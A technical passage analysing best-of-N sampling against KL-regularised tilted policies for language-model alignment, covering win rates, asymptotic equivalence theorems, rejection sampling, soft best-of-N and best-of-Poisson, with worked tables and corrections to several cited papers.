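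The compromise did well in the paper's experiments on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. At similar win rates, DPO and a related method nearly doubled the average length of responses, while BoNBoN changed it little. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results, so the experiments measure how well BoNBoN optimises a given score but do not show whether people would prefer its answers.

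### The best win rate at a given KL divergence

If the aim is to beat the reference model as often as possible, the reward to maximise is the rank itself. In the continuous case, a response of rank F(y) outscores a fresh reference draw with probability F(y), so a policy's win rate is E_π[F(y)]. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is therefore the tilted policy for the reward F:

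π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(c F(y)) / Z, with Z = (e^c − 1)/c

The constant c plays the part of 1/β and sets the KL divergence. Integrating over the rank gives

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c × (win rate) − log[(e^c − 1)/c]

(In the theorem as Gui and colleagues print it, the win rate is (e^c − 1)/c. That is the normalising constant, which is greater than 1, and a lemma in their appendix leads to the formula above.)

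Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats and a win rate of 0.800. The optimal policy reaches the same divergence at c ≈ 4.92, with a win rate of 0.804. The table adds two other values of N and, for comparison, a simpler rule that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. This rule samples until a response scores above a fixed threshold and returns that response.

| N | KL (nats) | Best-of-N | Optimum | Rewind-and-repeat at the same KL |
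|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.6667 | 0.6759 | 0.5878 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.8000 | 0.8040 | 0.7354 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.9091 | 0.9095 | 0.8770 |

The gap between best-of-N and the optimum is largest at N = 2, where it is 0.9 percentage points. For large N, it shrinks roughly as 1/(2N³). Rewind-and-repeat is much further from the optimum, so selecting on the reward does not guarantee a good trade-off.

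Best-of-N does so well because F^(N−1) is close to an exponential near the top of the ranking, where most of the selected responses lie. The two policies differ more at the bottom. At N = 4, the very worst responses have 3.6 per cent of their original density under the optimal policy and zero density under best-of-4. These responses are so rare under either policy that they hardly affect the win rate.

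Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is "essentially optimal" in win rate against KL divergence. This is correct for continuous rewards, but it leaves out the computation that sampling requires. Rewind-and-repeat with a threshold at the top quarter of responses draws four samples on average, the same number as best-of-4. Its win rate of 0.875 is higher than that of best-of-4, but so is its KL divergence, at 1.386 nats compared with 0.636.

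The result also depends on KL divergence being a good measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that their KL estimates did not reflect. The win rate here is defined by the same reward that is used to select responses. If that reward is a proxy, then best-of-N is nearly optimal for the win rate under the proxy.

### A conjectured upper limit

A finite set of responses lowers both the KL divergence and the win rate of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between them never improves as a result. The continuous win rate is τ = N/(N + 1), and using this to eliminate N from the KL formula gives

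ℓ(τ) = log[τ/(1 − τ)] + 1/τ − 2

The conjecture is that best-of-N with win rate τ has a KL divergence of at least ℓ(τ) for any reference model and any N. Beirami and colleagues do not prove this, and no proof or refutation seems to have been published since.

A small example shows that the conjecture is false as stated. Suppose a model has four possible responses with reference probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, from worst to best. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. Counting ties as half, their average chances of beating a fresh draw are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the win rate is 0.652. The KL divergence is

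0.16 log 0.4 + 0.20 log 1 + 0.28 log 1.4 + 0.36 log 1.8 ≈ 0.1592

Under the conjecture, a win rate of 0.652 requires at least ℓ(0.652) ≈ 0.1616 nats. At 0.1592 nats, the conjectured maximum win rate is about 0.651, and best-of-2 exceeds it by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

A slightly higher limit does hold for every policy. To prove this, we arrange the responses as segments of a line from 0 to 1, as in the derivation of π_N, and spread a policy's probability for each response evenly over its segment. This gives a continuous policy with the same KL divergence. Its average position on the line equals the original policy's win rate, because the midpoint of each segment is that response's chance of winning, with ties counted as half. The original policy therefore cannot have a higher win rate than the exp(cF) optimum at the same KL divergence, which is 0.660 at 0.1592 nats. The conjecture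 fails only within the narrow band between the continuous best-of-N curve and this optimum.

### When tilting by the original reward gives the same policy

The results so far replace the reward with a function of rank. Developers who penalise KL divergence in reinforcement learning normally use the reward model's raw score, and Amini and colleagues state that best-of-N is not the optimal policy for that problem.

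Balasundaram and Rameshwar found the exact condition under which the two policies coincide. Their theorem treats the whole output as a single step and assumes that independent draws never have equal rewards. The proof sets the two density ratios equal:

N F(y)^(N−1) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logs shows that log F must be a linear function of the reward. If b is the highest possible reward, where F = 1, then

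F(y) = exp[(r(y) − b) / (β(N − 1))]

The chance that a reference response scores at most r must therefore follow this exponential curve up to b. Any reward with this distribution makes the policies equal, and no other reward does. (Balasundaram and Rameshwar write β for the multiplier of the reward, which is 1/β in the notation used here.)

The condition means that the shortfall from the best possible score, b − r, has an exponential distribution with mean β(N − 1). Scores cluster just below a hard maximum, with a long tail of bad responses. If a reward has this shape, with mean shortfall s, setting β = s/(N − 1) makes the two policies agree at every N. Best-of-N then follows the entire KL-constrained frontier for the original reward.

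How far apart are the policies when the condition fails? An identity in an appendix by Mroueh makes this easy to calculate. With β again as the price of KL divergence, and with both policies at the same distance from the reference, it reduces to

KL(π_N ‖ π_β) = [E_{π_β}(r) − E_{π_N}(r)] / β

The shortfall in expected reward is therefore β times the KL divergence between the two policies. The table applies this to four reward distributions at N = 4, with β chosen so that the tilted policy also has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats from the reference.

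| Distribution of rewards under π_ref | Mean reward, best-of-4 | Mean reward, tilted | KL(π_N ‖ π_β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail below a maximum of 0 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.020 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 0.111 |
| Exponential tail above a minimum of 0 | 2.083 | 2.587 | 0.309 |

The two policies differ because they treat the upper tail of the reward differently. If a few responses score far above the rest, the tilted policy gives them extra weight that grows exponentially with their lead, while best-of-N uses only their rank. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, tilting shifts the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, whereas best-of-4 reduces it to 0.70. The gap between the policies also widens with N. At N = 100, the mean reward is 2.51 for best-of-N and 2.69 for tilting,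 and the KL divergence between the policies is 0.49 nats. If the upper tail is heavier than exponential, Z is infinite for every β and the tilted policy does not exist, although best-of-N still works.

This is why Choi and colleagues, whose forecasts assume tilting by the raw score, treat best-of-N as a different kind of rule.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also consider what happens when the output comes from a finite vocabulary. They take d equally likely outcomes and give the i-th from the bottom the reward b + β(N − 1) log(i/d), the discrete version of the reward that makes the policies equal. For N of 4 or more,

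KL(π_N ‖ π_β) = N / (8(N − 2)d²) + O(1/d³)

Doubling the number of outcomes cuts the discrepancy to about a quarter. With N = 4 and 100 outcomes, the leading term is 0.000025 nats. The result measures the error from treating a finite set as continuous, for a reward that would otherwise fit perfectly. If the reward has the wrong shape, adding outcomes does not remove the discrepancy. With evenly spaced rewards, for example, the discrepancy at N = 4 would approach the 0.020 nats in the table above as the number of outcomes grew.

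Finite sets also allow some exact matches that the continuous theorem does not cover. With two outcomes, some β always gives a match. With three or more, a match requires a specific spacing between rewards, which generally changes with N.

### The role of the reward scale

The three-outcome example shows that different policies can have similar average rewards. At N = 4, best-of-N has a KL divergence of 0.445 nats from the reference. The tilted policy reaches the same divergence at β ≈ 0.633.

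| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 1.34 |
| Tilted | 0.054 | 0.523 | 0.423 | 1.37 |

The expected rewards differ by about 2 per cent, but the tilted policy returns A, the worst response, almost seven times as often. It offsets this by also returning the best response more often. The difference might not matter if A were mildly unhelpful, but if A were dangerous, a user would see it about once in 19 answers instead of once in 123. On a plot of reward against KL divergence, the two policies would be nearly the same point.

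The tilted policy can change when the rewards change size but keep their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who fixes β gets a policy further from the reference. A developer who fixes the KL budget gets the same policy as before, because β doubles too. Widening only some of the gaps between rewards changes the tilted policy even at a fixed KL budget. In the next table, the reward of C varies while the KL divergence stays at 0.445 nats.

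| Rewards of A, B and C | Tilted policy | Expected reward, tilted | Expected reward, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1.314 | 0.008, 0.648, 0.344 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.054, 0.523, 0.423 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 5 | 0.127, 0.409, 0.464 | 2.73 | 2.37 |

Best-of-4 is the same policy in all three cases. In the first row, the rewards are spaced so that the tilted policy matches best-of-4 exactly. As the reward of C grows, the tilted policy uses more of its KL budget to raise the probability of C and less to lower the probability of A, because the difference in reward between A and B matters less by comparison.

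The reward scale also affects how a method treats different prompts. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. With β = 1 for both, the tilted policy moves 0.5 nats from the reference on the first prompt and 4.5 nats on the second. Best-of-4 moves 0.636 nats on each. A single β is right if a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt. If the reward model just produces more scattered scores on some topics, a single β moves the policy furthest from the reference on those topics.

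The choice between the tilted policy and best-of-N therefore depends on whether the size of reward differences matters or only their order. Gui and colleagues argue that preference data identify a reward only up to its order, which makes win rate the natural goal. This is true of the data if people always choose the higher-reward response. But reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. The size of a difference is then informative, because a large one means that nearly everyone prefers the same response. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong goal where rewards have an absolute scale, since it counts narrow and decisive wins equally.

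## Equivalence for very long outputs

When an output is a single step and independent draws never have equal rewards, best-of-N matches the tilted policy for the raw reward only if the rewards have one particular distribution. Yang and colleagues prove a result for very long outputs that does not require this distribution. The result has three main premises, none of which real language models satisfy exactly.

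The theorem assumes that the model is memoryless, so it draws each of the m tokens of a response independently from one fixed distribution p. The vocabulary is finite, and every token has at least some minimum probability. The reward is additive, so a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' scores. The number of samples is N = exp(mδ), which grows exponentially as the length m tends to infinity. Best-of-N is never more than log N = mδ nats from the reference policy, so δ is the KL budget per token.

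The tilted policy π_β in the comparison has a total budget of mδ nats. The theorem states that

(1/m) KL(π_N ‖ π_β) → 0 as m → ∞

### Why both methods reach the same token frequencies

Under the first two premises, a response's probability and reward depend only on how often each token appears in it, not on the order of the tokens.

Since the reward is a sum over tokens, exp(r/β) is a product with one factor per token. The tilted policy therefore also draws its tokens independently, each from a tilted distribution p_β proportional to p exp(r/β), and each token contributes δ nats to the KL divergence. In a long response, the token frequencies settle close to p_β.

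For best-of-N, the proof counts how many candidates have each set of frequencies. The probability that one draw from the reference policy has frequencies f is about exp(−m KL(f ‖ p)), apart from a factor that varies only polynomially with m. Balsubramani (2024), in *Entropy, concentration, and learning*, traces this calculation to Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases in 1877. Among exp(mδ) draws, the expected number with frequencies f is therefore about

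exp(m [δ − KL(f ‖ p)])

For large m, this number is very large if f is less than δ nats from p and practically zero if f is further away. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest reward, so it returns the frequencies with the highest average reward within δ nats of p. Finding these frequencies is the KL-constrained problem for a single token, and its solution is p_β.

Suppose that A, B and C from the three-outcome example are now tokens, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and scores 0, 1 and 2. With δ = 0.182, the tilted frequencies are 0.112, 0.611 and 0.277. For an output of 100 tokens, N is about 83 million. Frequencies of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 would give a higher score, but their KL divergence from p is 0.354 nats, and the expected number of candidates with those frequencies is less than one ten-millionth.

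With three tokens, the possible frequencies form a triangle. The frequencies exactly δ nats from p lie on a curve around p, and those with equal average reward lie on a straight line. Both methods end up at the point on the curve with the highest average reward, where an equal-reward line touches the curve.

### From similar rewards to similar policies

Similar token frequencies give similar average rewards. To get from there to a small KL divergence, Yang and colleagues prove a lemma that holds for any reference policy and any reward. If π is no further from π_ref than the tilted policy is, then

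KL(π ‖ π_β) ≤ (1/β) × (E_{π_β}[r] − E_π[r])

The factor 1/β is the strength of the tilt, and the bracket is the reward shortfall of π. To prove the lemma, rearrange the equation that showed the tilted policy to be the unique optimum of the penalised problem:

KL(π ‖ π_β) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Choosing π = π_β makes the left-hand side zero, so

0 = KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) − E_{π_β}[r]/β + log Z

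Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

KL(π ‖ π_β) = [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)] + (1/β)(E_{π_β}[r] − E_π[r])

The square bracket is zero or negative by assumption, which proves the lemma. If the two policies are equally far from the reference, the bracket is zero, which gives the equality that underlies the earlier table of reward distributions. The full identity is standard. Yu (2022) uses it in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* to study the probabilities of rare events, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states an equivalent form for KL-regularised training.

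In the original three-outcome example, best-of-4 and the tilted policy with β ≈ 0.633 are both 0.445 nats from the reference. Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 1.336, which is 0.033 less than the tilted policy's 1.369. Multiplying this shortfall by the tilt strength of 1.58 gives 0.052 nats, which matches a direct calculation of KL(π_4 ‖ π_β).

The lemma is much looser if π uses less than the full budget. The theorem sets the budget to log N, which is 1.386 nats at N = 4. The tilted policy with that budget has a tilt strength of 3.12 and an expected reward of 1.783, so the shortfall is 0.447. The lemma then gives an upper bound of 1.40 nats on the divergence between the policies, while the true value is 0.46.

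Yang and colleagues finish the proof by applying the lemma to whole responses. Best-of-N meets the condition because its KL divergence from the reference is at most log N nats. The tilt strength depends on δ but not on the length m. Best-of-N's average reward per token approaches that of the tilted policy, so the total reward shortfall and the KL divergence between the two policies both grow more slowly than m.

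### A ten-token example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and whose scores are the logs of 2/3, 1/9 and 2/9. They set δ to 0.11 and m to 10, so N is exp(1.1), or about 3. The tilted token frequencies are about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45. They plot the average token frequencies in the output of best-of-3 and call them "remarkably close" to the tilted frequencies.

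Calculated directly, the average frequencies under best-of-3 are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.49, only about halfway from the reference to the tilted policy. They could not be much closer, because best-of-3 is at most log 3 − 2/3 = 0.43 nats from the reference, while the tilted policy is 1.1 nats from it. A tilted policy limited to 0.43 nats has frequencies of 0.31, 0.21 and 0.48, which nearly match those of best-of-3. Setting the budget to log N overstates the KL divergence of best-of-N by almost a nat when N is large. This error is most of the budget for an output of ten tokens but a negligible share for one of ten thousand.

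### KL per token and total KL

Yang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the two distributions "must be close in KL divergence", and they say in their introduction that the divergence is vanishingly small. Their theorem proves only that the divergence divided by the output length tends to zero, so the total divergence may still grow.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy grows like ½ log m, where m is the number of scores that make up the total reward. Under the tilted policy these scores are independent, so the spread of their sum increases like √m. The best-of-N reward is the maximum of a very large number of sums, and it stays within a band whose width does not increase with m. The tilted policy's reward falls in that band with a probability that shrinks like 1/√m, which gives the ½ log m growth in the divergence.

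The same growth appears if one conditions on a high total reward instead of taking a maximum. Balsubramani gives an exact identity in which the log-probability of such a rare event equals −m KL(p_β ‖ p) minus the total KL divergence of the conditioned responses from the tilted policy. Yu proves that, under mild conditions, the probability of the event is exp(−m KL(p_β ‖ p)) multiplied by a factor of order 1/√m. The total divergence must therefore be about ½ log m. (Balsubramani writes that it tends to zero, but the identity gives this only after division by the length.)

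The next table assumes that each token's score is normally distributed and that δ = 0.1. The reward gain is the increase in mean reward over the reference policy.

| Length m | N | Best-of-N's gain as a share of the tilted policy's | Total KL(π_N ‖ π_β), nats | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 × 10⁴ | 90% | 0.93 | 0.0093 |
| 500 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 97% | 1.67 | 0.0033 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹⁷ | 99.6% | 2.80 | 0.0006 |

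As the length increases, the rewards under best-of-N and the tilted policy converge and the KL per token falls, but the two policies become easier to tell apart. The standard deviation of the total reward under best-of-N is about 0.3 times that under the tilted policy at 100 tokens, and about 0.13 times at 500 tokens.

The small KL per token does imply that short excerpts are similar under best-of-N and the tilted policy. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, every set of k tokens in its output has the same distribution, wherever the tokens are. The tilted policy draws tokens independently, so the total KL divergence is at least the sum of the divergences of separate blocks. A 500-token output contains 50 blocks of ten, so each block's divergence from the tilted policy is at most 1.67/50, or 0.033 nats. *An Abelian theorem with application to the conditional Gibbs principle* (2013) makes a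 similar point about sequences conditioned on their sum. Short blocks of these sequences behave like independent draws from a tilted distribution, but blocks nearly as long as the whole sequence do not.

Selecting responses by their total score makes the tokens within a response depend on each other. Yang and colleagues show this for best-of-2 with two-token responses, using the three tokens from their illustration. The highest-scoring token appears in the first position with probability 0.334. If the positions were independent, it would fill both with probability 0.112. The actual probability is 0.078, because a response that already has one high-scoring token depends less on a second to win.

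The two policies also differ in how often they give unusually poor responses. Yang and colleagues conjecture that unusual average rewards become rare at the same exponential rate under both, but Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a bound that contradicts this for low rewards. The probability that best-of-N's average reward falls short of its limit by a fixed amount shrinks at least as fast as exp(−exp(γm)) for some positive γ, to leading order in the exponent. Under the tilted policy, it shrinks only exponentially. With the normal scores in the table and 100 tokens, the tilted policy's reward falls more than one standard deviation below its mean 16 per cent of the time, while best-of-N's reward falls below the same level about 0.3 per cent of the time.

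### Tokens with memory

Language models choose each token based on earlier ones, so Balasundaram and Rameshwar's extension of October 2026 replaces independent tokens with a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a whole context window, meaning the prompt and a fixed number of recent tokens. The reward is a sum of scores for pairs of adjacent states, so it can penalise repetition, for example.

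The proof now uses counts of transitions instead of tokens. Suppose a model writes with two symbols, switches from one to the other with probability 0.2 at each step, and earns one point per switch. Tilting with β = 1 raises the probability of a switch to 0.40, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.109 nats per transition. Each symbol still makes up half of the text, so the change can't be detected from token frequencies alone.

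In general, tilting has to take account of where a transition leads. Let P_ij be the reference probability of moving from state i to state j, and r_ij the score for doing so. The tilted policy multiplies P_ij by exp(r_ij/β), but the results no longer sum to 1 for each i. For long outputs the correct transition probabilities approach

P_ij exp(r_ij/β) h_j / (λ h_i)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P_ij exp(r_ij/β), and h is the corresponding eigenvector. The number h_j is large if state j leads to high scores later on. The tilted policy will therefore accept a low score now to reach a better state. Near the end of a response there is less future to plan for, so the last few transitions follow different probabilities.

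Under these assumptions, with N = exp(mδ), the average reward of best-of-N approaches the highest achievable by any stationary chain at δ nats per transition. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy, divided by m, tends to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove the theorem in this normalised form, though they also describe the two distributions simply as asymptotically close.

The extension still requires outputs that are long compared with the model's memory. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of three tokens has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible states. If the window covers the entire response, as it usually does in practice, the chain never returns to an earlier state and the limit does not describe any response the model writes. The chain also has a fixed length, whereas a language model can end its response at any token. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes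 that the KL divergence of a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token only if the probabilities include termination. Best-of-N can therefore use part of its KL budget to make responses longer or shorter, which neither theorem covers.

### Sample sizes and rewards in practice

As responses get longer, the required number of samples quickly becomes too large to draw. At δ = 0.1, a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 500 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. The 2,048 samples that Stiennon and colleagues used in their largest test would be enough for only 76 tokens.

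In practice developers fix N, so the KL budget per token shrinks as responses get longer. With N = 64 the total budget is at most 4.16 nats, or 0.008 nats per token over 500 tokens. The theorem's conclusion is then true but uninformative. The total divergence between best-of-N and a tilted policy with the same KL budget stays bounded, so the divergence per token goes to zero as length grows. The same is true of the divergence between best-of-N and the unmodified reference policy.

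If N is fixed and the reward is a sum of many small independent scores, the reward is approximately normally distributed, by the central limit theorem. As responses get longer, the total KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy at equal distance from the reference therefore levels off at its value for normal rewards, which is 0.11 nats at N = 4 and 0.49 nats at N = 100.

Yang and colleagues also report an experiment with single-step outputs in which the policies were much closer. For randomly generated p and q over more than 1,000 outcomes, with log q as the reward, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for N up to 1,000. They call this result striking but do not explain it. The reason may be how they generated q. A common method is to draw uniform random numbers and divide them by their sum. The log of a uniform number is below its maximum by an exponentially distributed amount,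 and the two policies coincide under exactly this condition. If q were instead drawn uniformly from all probability distributions, the divergence at N = 100 would be about 0.3 nats for a very large number of outcomes.

The theorem helps explain why best-of-N does so well on plots of reward against KL divergence. If a score is the sum of many small contributions from across a response, no single contribution can produce the heavy upper tail that favours tilting, and best-of-N loses little reward. But this does not justify substituting best-of-16 for a KL-regularised policy, or assuming that the two fail equally often.

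Learned reward models score a response as a whole, and their training does not require the score to be additive. For example, one false step can ruin a proof, and a summary may be useless unless it includes both of two facts. The theorem can fail completely without additivity, but additivity is not always necessary. With a pass/fail reward, the two policies match exactly for some β if best-of-N breaks ties at random.

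Suppose a faulty reward model gives an enormous bonus to one strange kind of response, which the reference policy produces with probability exp(−2mδ). A policy can return such a response half of the time with a KL divergence of about mδ nats from the reference, and the tilted policy does so if the bonus is large enough to outweigh all other scores. Best-of-N with exp(mδ) samples finds one with probability of only about exp(−mδ). For m = 100 tokens and δ = 0.1, that is about 1 in 22,000, compared with about 1 in 2 for the tilted policy. Best-of-N selects ordinary improvements instead, and the KL divergence between the two policies stays close to δ nats per token however long the responses are.

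## Sampling the KL-regularised optimum itself

A developer can draw exact samples from the tilted policy π_β, without any training, by rejection sampling from π_ref. This takes many draws when β is small, and it requires knowing the highest reward that any response can get. Several newer samplers avoid one or both problems but are only approximate.

### Exact rejection sampling

Draw a response y from π_ref and accept it with probability

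exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest possible reward. If y fails, discard it and draw again. A top response always passes, and a response whose reward is lower by β passes 37 per cent of the time. (This is rejection sampling in the statistical sense, not best-of-N under another name.)

The chance that a single draw is y and also passes is π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). This is proportional to π_β(y), so the accepted response follows the tilted policy exactly. Summing over all responses gives an acceptance rate of Z exp(−r_max/β), and therefore

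expected number of draws = exp(r_max/β) / Z

The right-hand side is also the factor by which tilting multiplies the probability of a top response. In the three-outcome example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, setting β ≈ 0.633 raises the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.423, so an accepted response takes 4.2 draws on average. Best-of-4 uses about the same number of draws, has the same KL divergence from the reference and earns slightly less reward. However, the number of draws is less predictable with rejection sampling, and about one response in 220 needs more than 20.

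No sampler that returns one of its own draws can sample from the tilted policy with fewer draws on average than rejection sampling. If a sampler makes D draws on average, a response with reference probability p appears among them Dp times on average, so the sampler returns that response with probability at most Dp. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of a top response by exp(r_max/β)/Z, so D must be at least that large, and rejection sampling uses exactly that many draws on average. The same argument extends the earlier cap on rare events to samplers with a random number of draws, with D in place of N.

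KL divergence cannot exceed the log of the largest probability ratio, so exact rejection sampling from a tilted policy 10 nats from the reference needs an average of at least e^10, or about 22,000, draws per answer. If rewards have an exponential tail below a maximum, so that best-of-N and the tilted policy coincide, it needs exactly N draws on average. If rewards are normally distributed, the ratio has no upper limit, so exact rejection sampling would need infinitely many draws on average.

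### When the highest reward is unknown

The maximum of a learned reward model is rarely known, so suppose the developer guesses a value M. If M is too high, sampling stays exact because every acceptance probability falls by the same factor, but the expected number of draws grows by a factor of exp((M − r_max)/β). In the example, guessing 4 instead of 2 raises the expected number of draws from 4.2 to 100 at β ≈ 0.633, and from 9 to about 27,000 at β = 0.25.

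A guess that is too low changes the output distribution. The formula then gives acceptance probabilities above 1 for the best responses, so in practice the sampler always accepts them, regardless of their exact rewards. It therefore draws from the tilted policy for a reward clipped at M. With M = 1 and β ≈ 0.633, the sampler always accepts both B and C. The output probabilities of A, B and C are 0.081, 0.788 and 0.131, although the target for C is 0.423.

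Using the best score so far as the maximum does not work either, because the first draw is then always accepted and the result is an ordinary sample from π_ref.

### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling et al., 2025) proposes a sampler that does not need r_max. It draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ is a temperature. The procedure becomes best-of-N as λ tends to zero, because the highest-scoring response is then always picked. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform and the output returns to π_ref.

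If λ stays fixed and N grows, the output approaches the tilted policy with β = λ. The exact distribution shows why:

π_{N,λ}(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) × E[1/Ẑ]

Here Ẑ is the average weight in a batch of y and N − 1 fresh draws. When N is large, Ẑ is close to Z, and replacing Ẑ with Z gives the formula for the tilted policy.

The paper bounds the remaining error by

KL(π_β ‖ π_{N,λ}) ≤ log(1 + V/N)

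where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under π_ref, divided by Z². The divergence here is an average over the tilted policy, the reverse of the order used for best-of-N above. For the proof, note that the mean of 1/Ẑ is at least 1 divided by the mean of Ẑ. It follows that

π_β(y)/π_{N,λ}(y) ≤ 1 + [exp(r(y)/λ)/Z − 1]/N

The right-hand side averages to 1 + V/N over draws from π_β. An average of logs never exceeds the log of the average, which gives the bound.

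If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N for any model. With this bound, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes about 28 samples at λ = 1, 140 at λ = 0.5, 3,700 at λ = 0.2 and 550,000 at λ = 0.1. The divergence is at most ε whenever λ is at least 1/log(1 + 4Nε), which is about 0.62 for N = 100 and ε = 0.01. The bound is too loose to be useful when λ is small, where the sampler is close to ordinary best-of-N.

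Again for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward of soft best-of-N falls short of the tilted policy's by at most a fraction (D − 1)/(D − 1 + N), where D = exp(1/λ)/Z. With N = 10D, soft best-of-N therefore loses less than a tenth of the tilted policy's expected reward. If the highest reward is 1, D is also the expected number of draws for exact rejection sampling.

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also claim that the 1/N rate for the divergence cannot be improved, but this is contradicted by their own test case, which has two outcomes with rewards 0 and 1. With equally likely outcomes, λ = 1 and N = 10, the tilted policy returns the better outcome with probability 0.731 and soft best-of-10 with probability 0.712. The divergence is 0.0009 nats, while the paper's formula gives 0.021. Their calculation leaves out the random variation of Ẑ, which cancels the term of order 1/N. For a finite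 set of responses and a fixed λ, the divergence shrinks like 1/N².

### An example where best-of-N falls short

The paper illustrates the tilted policy's advantage over best-of-N with three outcomes whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. On a plot of reward against KL divergence, best-of-N stays visibly below the tilted policy until N is about 50. At N = 4, best-of-N has a KL divergence of 0.425 nats and an expected reward of 0.239. The tilted policy with the same divergence has λ ≈ 0.336 and an expected reward of 0.318, a third higher. At N = 50, the expected rewards are 0.770 for best-of-N and 0.778 for the tilted policy.

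Much of best-of-4's KL divergence comes from moving probability from the worst outcome to the middle one, which gains little reward. The tilted policy leaves the worst outcome with probability 0.47 and raises the best to 0.34.

Soft best-of-N can approximate the tilted policy here, but only with enough samples. Soft best-of-4 cannot return the top outcome more than 18.5 per cent of the time at any λ, because four draws contain it no more often than that. With 100 samples and λ = 0.336, soft best-of-N returns the top outcome 32.7 per cent of the time, close to the target of 34.0 per cent. Exact rejection sampling reaches the target with 6.8 draws on average. Soft best-of-N needs more samples, but its workload is fixed and can run in parallel, and it does not require knowing r_max.

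### Randomising N

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ, which a developer has to tune together. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. The method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 and runs best-of-N with the result as N, so it uses μ + 1 samples on average.

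To find its distribution, consider the chance that the selected response has a rank of at most u. The one guaranteed draw must fall at or below u, which has probability u. The number of additional draws above u has a Poisson distribution with mean μ(1 − u), so none occurs with probability exp(−μ(1 − u)). Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the density

(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1))

Tilting by the rank would produce the exponential factor. The factor 1 + μu changes slowly by comparison, so the whole density is close to that of a tilted policy with a slightly stronger tilt.

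Khalaf and colleagues assume that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which makes the reward equal to the rank. They compare best-of-Poisson with the tilted policy that has the same expected reward, and report from a numerical evaluation that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.007 nats higher. Their formulas appear to give an even smaller gap, about 0.0007 nats at μ = 3 and less at μ = 1 and μ = 10. For ordinary best-of-N, the same comparison gives a gap of about 0.023 nats at N = 3.

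The paper says that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality because a developer can always convert scores to ranks, but the conversion changes the objective. Best-of-Poisson approximates the policy that maximises win rate at a given KL divergence, and its output does not depend on how far apart the rewards are. In the example with rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, best-of-Poisson at 0.425 nats gets an expected reward of 0.247, barely more than best-of-4's 0.239 and far below the tilted policy's 0.318. It can therefore stand in for KL-regularised training on ranks, but not in general for training on raw scores, contrary to what the paper suggests.

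### Drawing until a threshold is passed

The rewind-and-repeat rule, which Beirami and colleagues compare with best-of-N, accepts the first response whose reward reaches a fixed threshold. Let w be the probability that a reference draw reaches the threshold. In the continuous case, the accepted response's rank is uniformly distributed between 1 − w and 1, so its average rank, which is also the win rate, is 1 − w/2. The rule multiplies the density of every acceptable response by 1/w, so the KL divergence is log(1/w). The expected number of draws is 1/w.

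Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of log 4 − 3/4, or 0.636 nats, and a win rate of 4/5. To match that divergence, the threshold rule needs w = exp(−0.636) = 0.529, which gives a win rate of 1 − 0.529/2, or about 0.735. The table also lists the other samplers at the same divergence, with the rank as the reward.

| Sampler | Average draws | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, w = 0.529 | 1.89 | 0.735 |
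| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.800 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.78 | 4.78 | 0.804 |
| Exact rejection sampling | 4.95 | 0.804 |

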